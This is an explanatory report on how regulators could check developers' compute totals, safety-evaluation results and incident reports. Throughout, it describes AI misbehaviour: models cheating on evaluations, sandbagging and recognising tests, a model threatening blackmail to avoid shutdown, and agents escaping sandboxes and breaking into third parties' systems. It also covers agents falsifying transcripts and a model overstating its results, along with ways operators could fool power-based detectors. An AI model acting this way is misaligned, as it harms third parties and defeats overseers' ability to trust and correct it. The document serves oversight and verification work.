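*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 with a probe outside the chip. From five-second recordings, its method distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The operator can fake readings from the chip's own software, but can't change what an outside probe measures without changing the work. The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. For three of them, a detector prepared for such disguises caught at least 99% of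 the training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learned what the permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But he tested only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, more than 2,000 times smaller than the one in our example.

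The detector depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples he used to set the alarm level stopped the detector from catching one kind of hidden training. The alarm also stayed silent during permitted work, so the inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. A regulator that used this method would need staff who could supervise the original recordings and make sure that the chips were doing only what the operator claimed.

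Regulators could more easily install one power meter at the entrance to a building than a meter on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

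Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. They note that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger an alarm, so a power analyst would have to investigate each alarm. More importantly for a regulator, an alarm shows that training is taking place, but not whether it used 3.6 × 10^25 or 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

"Compute accounting" is a more direct way to check the total. The operator declares everything its chips did, inspectors rerun samples of that work to verify them, and both sides add up the results. If the verified work accounts for nearly all of the chips' capacity, too little remains for a large hidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the hardware itself could issue receipts for each piece of work, which a developer could combine to show that it had never trained a model above a certain size.

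Neither idea is ready to replace an examiner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors may fail to reproduce even an honest run, because the results can depend on the exact hardware and on random variation within it. In some experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, so the problem may be manageable. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips from end to end did not yet exist, and that governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers would have to build it together. All of these methods require access to a developer's machines or power cables, whereas examiners today work mainly from documents.

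### Is compute still worth checking?

A regulator with all of these specialists might get an accurate compute figure and still learn little about how dangerous a model is. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws built around compute thresholds assumed that developers would keep improving their models mainly by making the first stage of training larger. He pointed to reports of disappointing returns from this approach, and to "reasoning" models, which improve their answers with extra computing that is done after a user asks a question and so isn't counted in the training total.

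*Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a fixed threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute. Small amounts of additional compute can also matter. Erben and colleagues describe a training stage that used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the model's total, and note that similar techniques can significantly improve specific capabilities. No examiner would notice if a developer left a stage that small out of its compute report.

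*The Closing Window* (2026) raises the more basic objection that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers may eventually be able to spread the training of dangerous models across many small sites, and better algorithms could make models below the threshold dangerous.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this but defend using compute to decide which models to examine first. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and outsiders can check it at least roughly. If regulators used capability tests instead, developers could train or prompt a model to do badly on them. If they used development cost, developers could disagree about which salaries and experiments to count. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

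This defence is convincing for a first filter, but the filter needs regular updating. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, because they expected 10^25 to catch too many older models. Their projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. At the upper end, a regulator could not examine every report closely, so its training engineers would have to choose which ones to check further.

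## Who can tell whether safety evaluations have been misreported?

A regulator can use compute figures to decide which models to examine first, but it needs evaluations to learn what those models can do. Some evaluations also assess a developer's safety procedures, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Much of this testing takes place inside the companies, so an examiner usually starts from a score that the developer chose to report.

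Suppose a developer reports that its new model never managed to break into a test network. Its staff took several steps to arrive at that result:

1. They wrote or borrowed a set of tasks.
2. They picked a version of the model to test.
3. They connected it to a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes it messages, and set limits on time and computing power.
4. They ran the tasks, perhaps several times each.
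5. They graded the attempts, by hand or with another model.
6. They decided which results to publish.

A mistake or a convenient choice at any step can change the score. In 2026 developers and testers disclosed several such measurement problems, all of them large. None is a proven case of misreporting, but they show that a score can change a lot without anyone lying.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

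SWE-bench Pro is a widely used test of programming skill. Its public part has 731 tasks from real software projects. For each task, a model must add a feature to a program and pass tests it can't see. Frontier models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks are broken, according to an audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 broken. Software engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five engineers on each, and found 249 broken. Some hidden tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so correct programs failed. Others checked too little, so incomplete programs passed. Some instructions left out requirements or misled the model.

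These faults both raise and lower scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks would score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have gained at least 10 percentage points from broken tasks. More tasks may be broken, because the engineers didn't review the 445 that the filter had let through.

Leaked tasks are a separate problem. If a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as a reason for abandoning an earlier version of the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks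 models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

If a test for a dangerous ability contains broken tasks, a developer could blame them when the score is worrying and not mention them when it is reassuring. An examiner has to read the tasks and a sample of failed attempts herself to notice this.

### Weak elicitation and different versions

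ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7% on that second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

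ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with features its own developer designed. Many press reports mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, after making the same comparison itself. Astra scored about 8 times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, but the mixed comparison makes it look almost 13 times as high.

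OpenAI had already objected to Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's staff were puzzled by the score because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that Sol did much better with a harness that retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations. The two sides disagreed publicly about how to measure a model, but both disclosed their settings.

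OpenAI had a good reason to look for the missing settings, because the low score made its product look bad. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score helps the developer, so its staff have less reason to check whether they missed something. The examiner therefore has to check. She could ask which other set-ups the team tried and what the model scored in each. She should also ask about limits on computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changed both a model's measured ability and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving.

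Evaluation results also depend on which version of the model was tested. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to attempt a cyberattack, so a low score is little evidence that it lacks the ability. If somebody later removes the safeguards, the score no longer applies. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says the institute asked developers for two versions, the one they planned to release and one trained only to be helpful. The institute was also considering doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models to save time, but called it an open question how similar a proxy has to be. Even if a proxy's results are reported accurately, they may not hold for the released model.

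### Models that cheat or recognise the test

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR (2026) could not settle on a figure. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

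| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

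Sol is not unusual. AISI checked its cybersecurity tests for cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Every model it checked had tried to cheat, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder reported rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI got these figures from an automated monitor that may have missed some attempts.

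Asking the models whether they cheated is not enough, because they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. For the results it publishes, AISI has people read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. These readers need enough technical skill to recognise a shortcut and enough judgement to decide what it means. A model that breaks out of a test to steal the answer has failed the task, but it may have shown a skill useful to a hacker. A developer that scores the run as a failure follows normal practice, but also gets a lower danger score.

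A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off computer environment, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. A model that can do this might behave better during tests than in use, or deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but an examiner can't yet assume that a model's score shows the most it can do.

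### What "no successes" proves

The developer in the opening example said that its model never broke into the network. How much that proves depends on the number of attempts. If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and treat it as the highest rate that the result is compatible with:

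(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 13.9%. The model could succeed about one time in seven, and the developer could still honestly report no successes. If it fails all 200 of 200 attempts, the bound is 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the bound. The developer would need 299 failures in a row to bring it below 1%.

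Even a 1.5% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, a model that makes 100 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts also need to be independent. Suppose the 200 attempts were 20 tries at each of 10 tasks, and the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The repeats then add no information, so the developer has only 10 observations, and the model might be able to do up to 26% of tasks of this kind. Real attempts usually fall between fully independent and fully redundant, and AISI has built a statistical tool called HiBayES to analyse such results.

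A report that a model never succeeded at a task can be meaningless if the developer chose which runs to report. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing every attempt in a batch of 20. A developer that ran five batches would have an 89% chance of getting at least one with no successes, and could publish only that batch without reporting a false number. An examiner could uncover this by asking for the log of every run and for the test plan, provided that the team wrote the plan before testing. AISI writes such a plan before it receives a model, setting out its methods, how it will score the answers, and the general form of its conclusions.

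OpenAI published a zero when it announced GPT-6 Astra. In a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, Astra did so in 0% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, had done so 48% of the time. A few weeks later, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned "supply-chain attacks" in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on.)

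This is close to a dispute over a developer's safety results, but both results can be true because the two organisations ran different tests. An examiner would want to know how many runs and how many separate tasks OpenAI's result of zero was based on, and whether Astra's safeguards were on. If the result is accurate, she has learned that it doesn't carry over to a different kind of test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that one can rarely learn much from evaluation results beyond the specific settings of the test.

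### Which specialists can check which step

No single profession covers all of these checks. An evaluation scientist designs tests of AI models and knows what would count as evidence. A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave or to get past its safeguards.

| How the result could mislead | What the examiner should ask for | Who can judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are faulty or too easy | Tasks, grading rules and failed attempts | Evaluation scientist and misuse specialist |
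| The model saw the tasks in training | Scores on new tasks of similar difficulty | Evaluation scientist |
| The testers didn't get the model's best performance | Harness settings, compute limits and scores in other set-ups | Red-teamer |
| The developer tested a different version | Dated records of the tested and released weights | Training engineer |
| The model cheated | Full transcripts | Cybersecurity specialist |
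| The developer reported only some of the runs | Log of every run and the original plan | Statistician and evasion specialist |
| The model recognised the test | The model's written reasoning and its behaviour in ordinary use | Evaluation scientist |

Evaluation scientists are also useful when a result looks alarming. A 2025 AISI report criticised many tests for "scheming", in which researchers check whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, because the tests often relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Much of the coverage didn't stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had kept closing off the model's other options. A regulator relying on this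 coverage might demand changes that the evidence didn't justify.

Red-teamers look for weaknesses that a fixed list of questions misses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests, and the refusal rates they produce, may not reveal how a model behaves in practice. A model may refuse a request at first but agree after the user rephrases it several times. A developer could honestly report that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, even though an experienced red-teamer might get past its refusals in an afternoon.

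Misuse specialists need to know their own subject well, as the chemistry benchmark DualChem illustrates. Its 600 questions are realistic ones whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed DualChem with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which chose the subject. Experts selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

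Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time on average, and the best were right about 67% of the time. The models often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused. A chemist, unlike a statistician, could tell whether the best models' wrong answers included the steps that stop an amateur from making a weapon. A model that got those steps wrong might be less dangerous than its score suggests, while one that got them right and failed on minor details might be more dangerous.

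A biologist also has to contend with the fact that nobody can safely test the most dangerous tasks directly, so evaluators use harmless substitutes. AISI relies on domain experts to help confirm that these substitutes are good ones. AISI also compares people who have an AI model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies show more directly whether a model helps a beginner, but they take too long to run for every risk. In cybersecurity, testers can have a model carry out a real attack on a simulated network, but a specialist still has to judge whether the model's method would work on other networks.

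### What it takes to rerun a test

An examiner who doubts a result may want to repeat the test, which requires access to the right model. AISI asks for the helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a way to fine-tune the model. It also asks to talk to the developer's own testers and see their results, to check whether its own tests bring out the model's full capabilities. For some tests, AISI has switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. But it did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which limited its study of cheating.

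AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, news reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The following month, a British minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it has the legal power to evaluate models itself.

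The examiner also needs tasks that the model hasn't seen, which is why DualChem's questions are unpublished. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST, of which CAISI is part, launched a testing programme that also uses withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keeping tasks secret is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can record every question. AISI therefore seeks guarantees that developers won't log its tests. Without such a guarantee, a regulator might have to treat a set of tasks as leaked after using it once.

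The costs that ARC Prize lists for running Astra on ARC-AGI-3, with both harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, total about $360,000, with each of the twelve results costing between about $17,000 and $50,000. A regulator could afford to repeat a few tests like this, but probably not everything in a developer's report. Staff time may be a tighter limit than computing costs. In its 2024 plan, AISI expected a light automated check to take one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting, and the deepest assessments to take several weeks. AISI spent two years building the software for this work and has published parts of it that other agencies could reuse.

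Dangerous tests also need secure facilities. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents with internet access took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then resumed most of its work around the end of September. By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. An agency that hires skilled hackers but no security engineers could cause the kind of harm it is testing for.

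### Is it enough to review the testing process?

Given these costs, a regulator might prefer to let the developer test its own model and then examine how it did so. The developer knows its model best, and different models need different tests. Other industries do something similar with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces her.

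Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough, and that proof the developer used the best available tests doesn't establish this. Safety cases need expert reviewers, and the paper lists building that capacity as an unsolved problem. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work and that critics think they give false assurance, although most people who use them think they work.

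Process reviewers also need a standard to compare the developer's methods with. An international network of government institutes completed its first guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute wanted to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but did not seek to impose requirements. For now, reviewers have to rely heavily on their own judgement of what careful testing looks like.

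A process review can uncover missing runs, a badly chosen version or weak elicitation. It is much less likely to uncover invented results, because a developer that makes up its scores can make up the log as well. To catch invented results, the regulator needs to rerun the test, with enough attempts to tell whether a different result could be luck. If the developer reports 0 successes in 20 attempts and the examiner gets 2 in 20, the difference may be luck. At a true success rate of 5%, the developer had a 36% chance of its result and the examiner had a 26% chance of getting at least two successes. If the developer had reported 0 in 200 and the examiner got 20 in 200, luck would be a very poor explanation, because at the same rate the chance of 200 failures in a row is less than one in 25,000.

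Replication also has the weakness that it repeats the original test's flaws. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test will probably do the same for the examiner. METR was partly reassured about Sol because OpenAI had caught and disclosed bad behaviour and had avoided training that might teach the model to hide its intentions. But METR warned that if later models seem better behaved, they may only have learned to evade detection, and that outsiders couldn't rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. A regulator would therefore have to examine the training process as well as the score.

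The two methods therefore work best together. Suppose a developer submits 40 results, two of them false, and the regulator can rerun only four. If it chooses at random, it has a 19% chance of picking at least one false result. If its examiners first read the plans and logs and narrow the list to ten suspicious results that include both false ones, the chance rises to 67%. The examiners should give priority to results that the developer is using to justify a release, because false results could do the most damage in that role.

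An examiner's own test can also be wrong. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the technical expertise to catch its errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. A regulator that reruns tests should let the developer see enough of its method to point out a broken task, but not so much that the tasks leak.

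## Who can tell whether incidents have been hidden or played down?

An examiner can't rerun an accident as she could a doubtful evaluation, so she has to reconstruct it from computer logs, messages and interviews, most of which only the developer can supply. If the developer never filed a report, she may not know that the accident happened.

### How an incident becomes a report

Before a regulator hears about an incident, the developer's staff have to do four things:

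1. Detect it. An automated monitor raises an alert, or a person notices something odd.
2. Classify it. Somebody decides what happened, how serious it was, and whether the law's definition covers it.
3. Escalate it. Those who noticed the problem tell the people who can stop the work and who know what the company has to report.
4. File it. Somebody writes an account and sends it to the right office.

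A company can lose an incident at any of these steps without anybody deciding to hide it. If 80% of incidents got through each of the four steps, only 41% (0.8^4) would reach the regulator.

An account can also become milder as it passes from engineers to the regulator, even if nobody lies. Suppose an engineer writes in her notes that an agent "broke into" a server. Her manager changes this to "accessed", and the lawyer who files the report writes "unexpected activity". An examiner who asks for the first notes as well as the final report can see what changed and ask why.

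AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems several times in 2026. Developers disclosed some of these incidents much faster than others, and not always by choice. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the incidents below, so most of the incident definitions in the Californian and New York laws would not cover them.

### The Medicare portal

During an internal OpenAI test in June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The non-public data it retrieved consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

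In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The timeline below follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on those messages. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
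| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old test and training runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's security team |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, rate the incident "low" in impact and take the portal offline | Agency executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency |
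| 17 September | The agency's head of information security briefs the minister's senior advisers | The responsible minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's office tells the prime minister's office | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | The public |

Most news reports date the breach to 18 June, and it was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time when the breach happened. A digital forensic examiner converts all timestamps to one time zone before comparing logs from two organisations, because otherwise an event can seem to come before its cause.

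Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. OpenAI seems not to have noticed the breach for the first 55 days. The Australian government hadn't noticed either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). For the other 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the incident but did not tell the agency.

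According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". It later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An examiner could test the explanation by comparing the record of 12 August with the email of 10 September. If the team had learned important facts in between, the delay had some purpose. If the email contained nothing OpenAI hadn't known in August, the examiner would want to know who had delayed sending it.

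That would not make the delay unlawful. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the incident raised questions about whether anyone had broken the law, and a government taskforce was to look into it. But a briefing for the minister on 18 September described the breach as having no regulatory implications. The government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The Australian side also lost time, partly because of how it classified the incident. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff responded as security staff normally do, by confirming it, fixing it and looking for further damage. "Low" was a fair rating for the data involved. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the rating took no account of the agent's behaviour. When the portal refused it some information,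 it found a way round the refusal. An AI safety specialist would have considered that the most important fact. Yet the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only after nine days, on the day the minister's office asked whether anybody had told it.

Governments can have their own reasons for keeping an incident quiet. The minister's staff worried that OpenAI would go public first, and the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask the company not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". An examiner should therefore read the victim's account as critically as the developer's. The sources also conflict on dates. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, but the released documents mention several discussions on 19 September.

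### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sealed-off environment and broke into its systems. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. The company's own technical report lists them:

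| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
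| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a security incident |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and staff connected it to the right test. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, even after the outage in July.

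A security responder who deals with alerts like these can judge whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision on 27 June, given what they knew. She would need to see the other alerts they handled that week, because one warning among hundreds is much easier to spot in hindsight. An accident investigator would ask why the responders in June apparently didn't know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. An examiner could apply those rules to the old alerts to see whether staff following them would have stopped the test in June.

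OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to confirm its own role in the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, so a regulator that questioned only one could have missed the connection.

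Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had published its own technical account by the end of July. Outsiders could then compare it with OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its first public notice. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections preserve a record of what a company knew and why its account changed, and that making corrections silently would be a failure of reporting.

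### What the outside investigators did

OpenAI also let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at the company over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and findings.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and about how OpenAI had put the data together. The second subject mattered because OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they weren't a fair sample of what the agents had done. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set.

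To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. By the same reasoning as for a test with no successes, an investigator who traced all 100 messages in a random sample could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of messages came from agents missing from her data.

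The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, whereas forensic examiners usually worry about tampering by people. METR could not rule out larger changes that it had missed.

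More than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. One agent left out a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if Sol had misled it. A regulator that works this way needs staff who can check an AI system's analysis against the original records, and preferably a model from a different developer.

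OpenAI agreed in advance to seven questions, which covered the agents' actions and reasoning but not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR said that, except where noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. METR took no payment, but it was aware that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. It said this had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

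An official with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. METR wants deeper investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

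Most of the agents in the break-in were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) warns that some of the most serious risks may arise before a model reaches the public, because developers often run more advanced models internally. An examiner who follows only product launches might not know that such a model exists.

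### Gemini and the three companies

In May 2026 Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the security of AI models, was measuring how well Google's Gemini could attack imaginary companies. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. Irregular told Google at the end of July, after learning of the Hugging Face break-in. The public found out in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported the incidents and Google confirmed them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

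Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported that Google said it had made sure the three companies knew about the incidents, and that a spokesperson said it had notified authorities. Google saw no need to tell the public because Gemini had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google also said the model had not acted against its training and that its safety checks had worked. OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to make similar incidents public.

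Google's reasons depend largely on one factual claim, that Gemini stopped each time it realised the company was real. A forensic examiner could check this by comparing the last action in Gemini's transcript with the last entry in the company's own access log. Any later activity in the log would show that the claim was wrong. Somebody experienced in reading models' reasoning would also have to look at what Gemini wrote before it logged in, because carrying on despite suspecting the site was real would be more worrying than mistaking it for part of the test. An interviewer could ask which authorities Google had notified, and when.

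Google apparently learned of the incident only when its contractor reported it, about two months later. Until then, a regulator that could question developers but not their contractors would not have been able to find out about it.

### Confirming a report of misuse

In the incidents so far, the models did things that their developers hadn't intended. A developer may also report that somebody else has used its model to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group of hackers, which it called GTG-1002, had used its model Claude for espionage. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic said it had closed the accounts, warned the organisations affected and contacted the authorities.

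Some outside researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and malicious files) that other security teams could have looked for in their own systems. A threat-intelligence analyst, who studies hacking groups and their methods, would need these traces and much more.

She would compare Claude's transcripts with the victims' logs to confirm that the campaign happened. The transcripts alone aren't enough, because Anthropic said that Claude had overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, so a count of successful break-ins based on Claude's reports could be too high. The count could also be too low if the hackers carried on with other tools after Anthropic closed their accounts.

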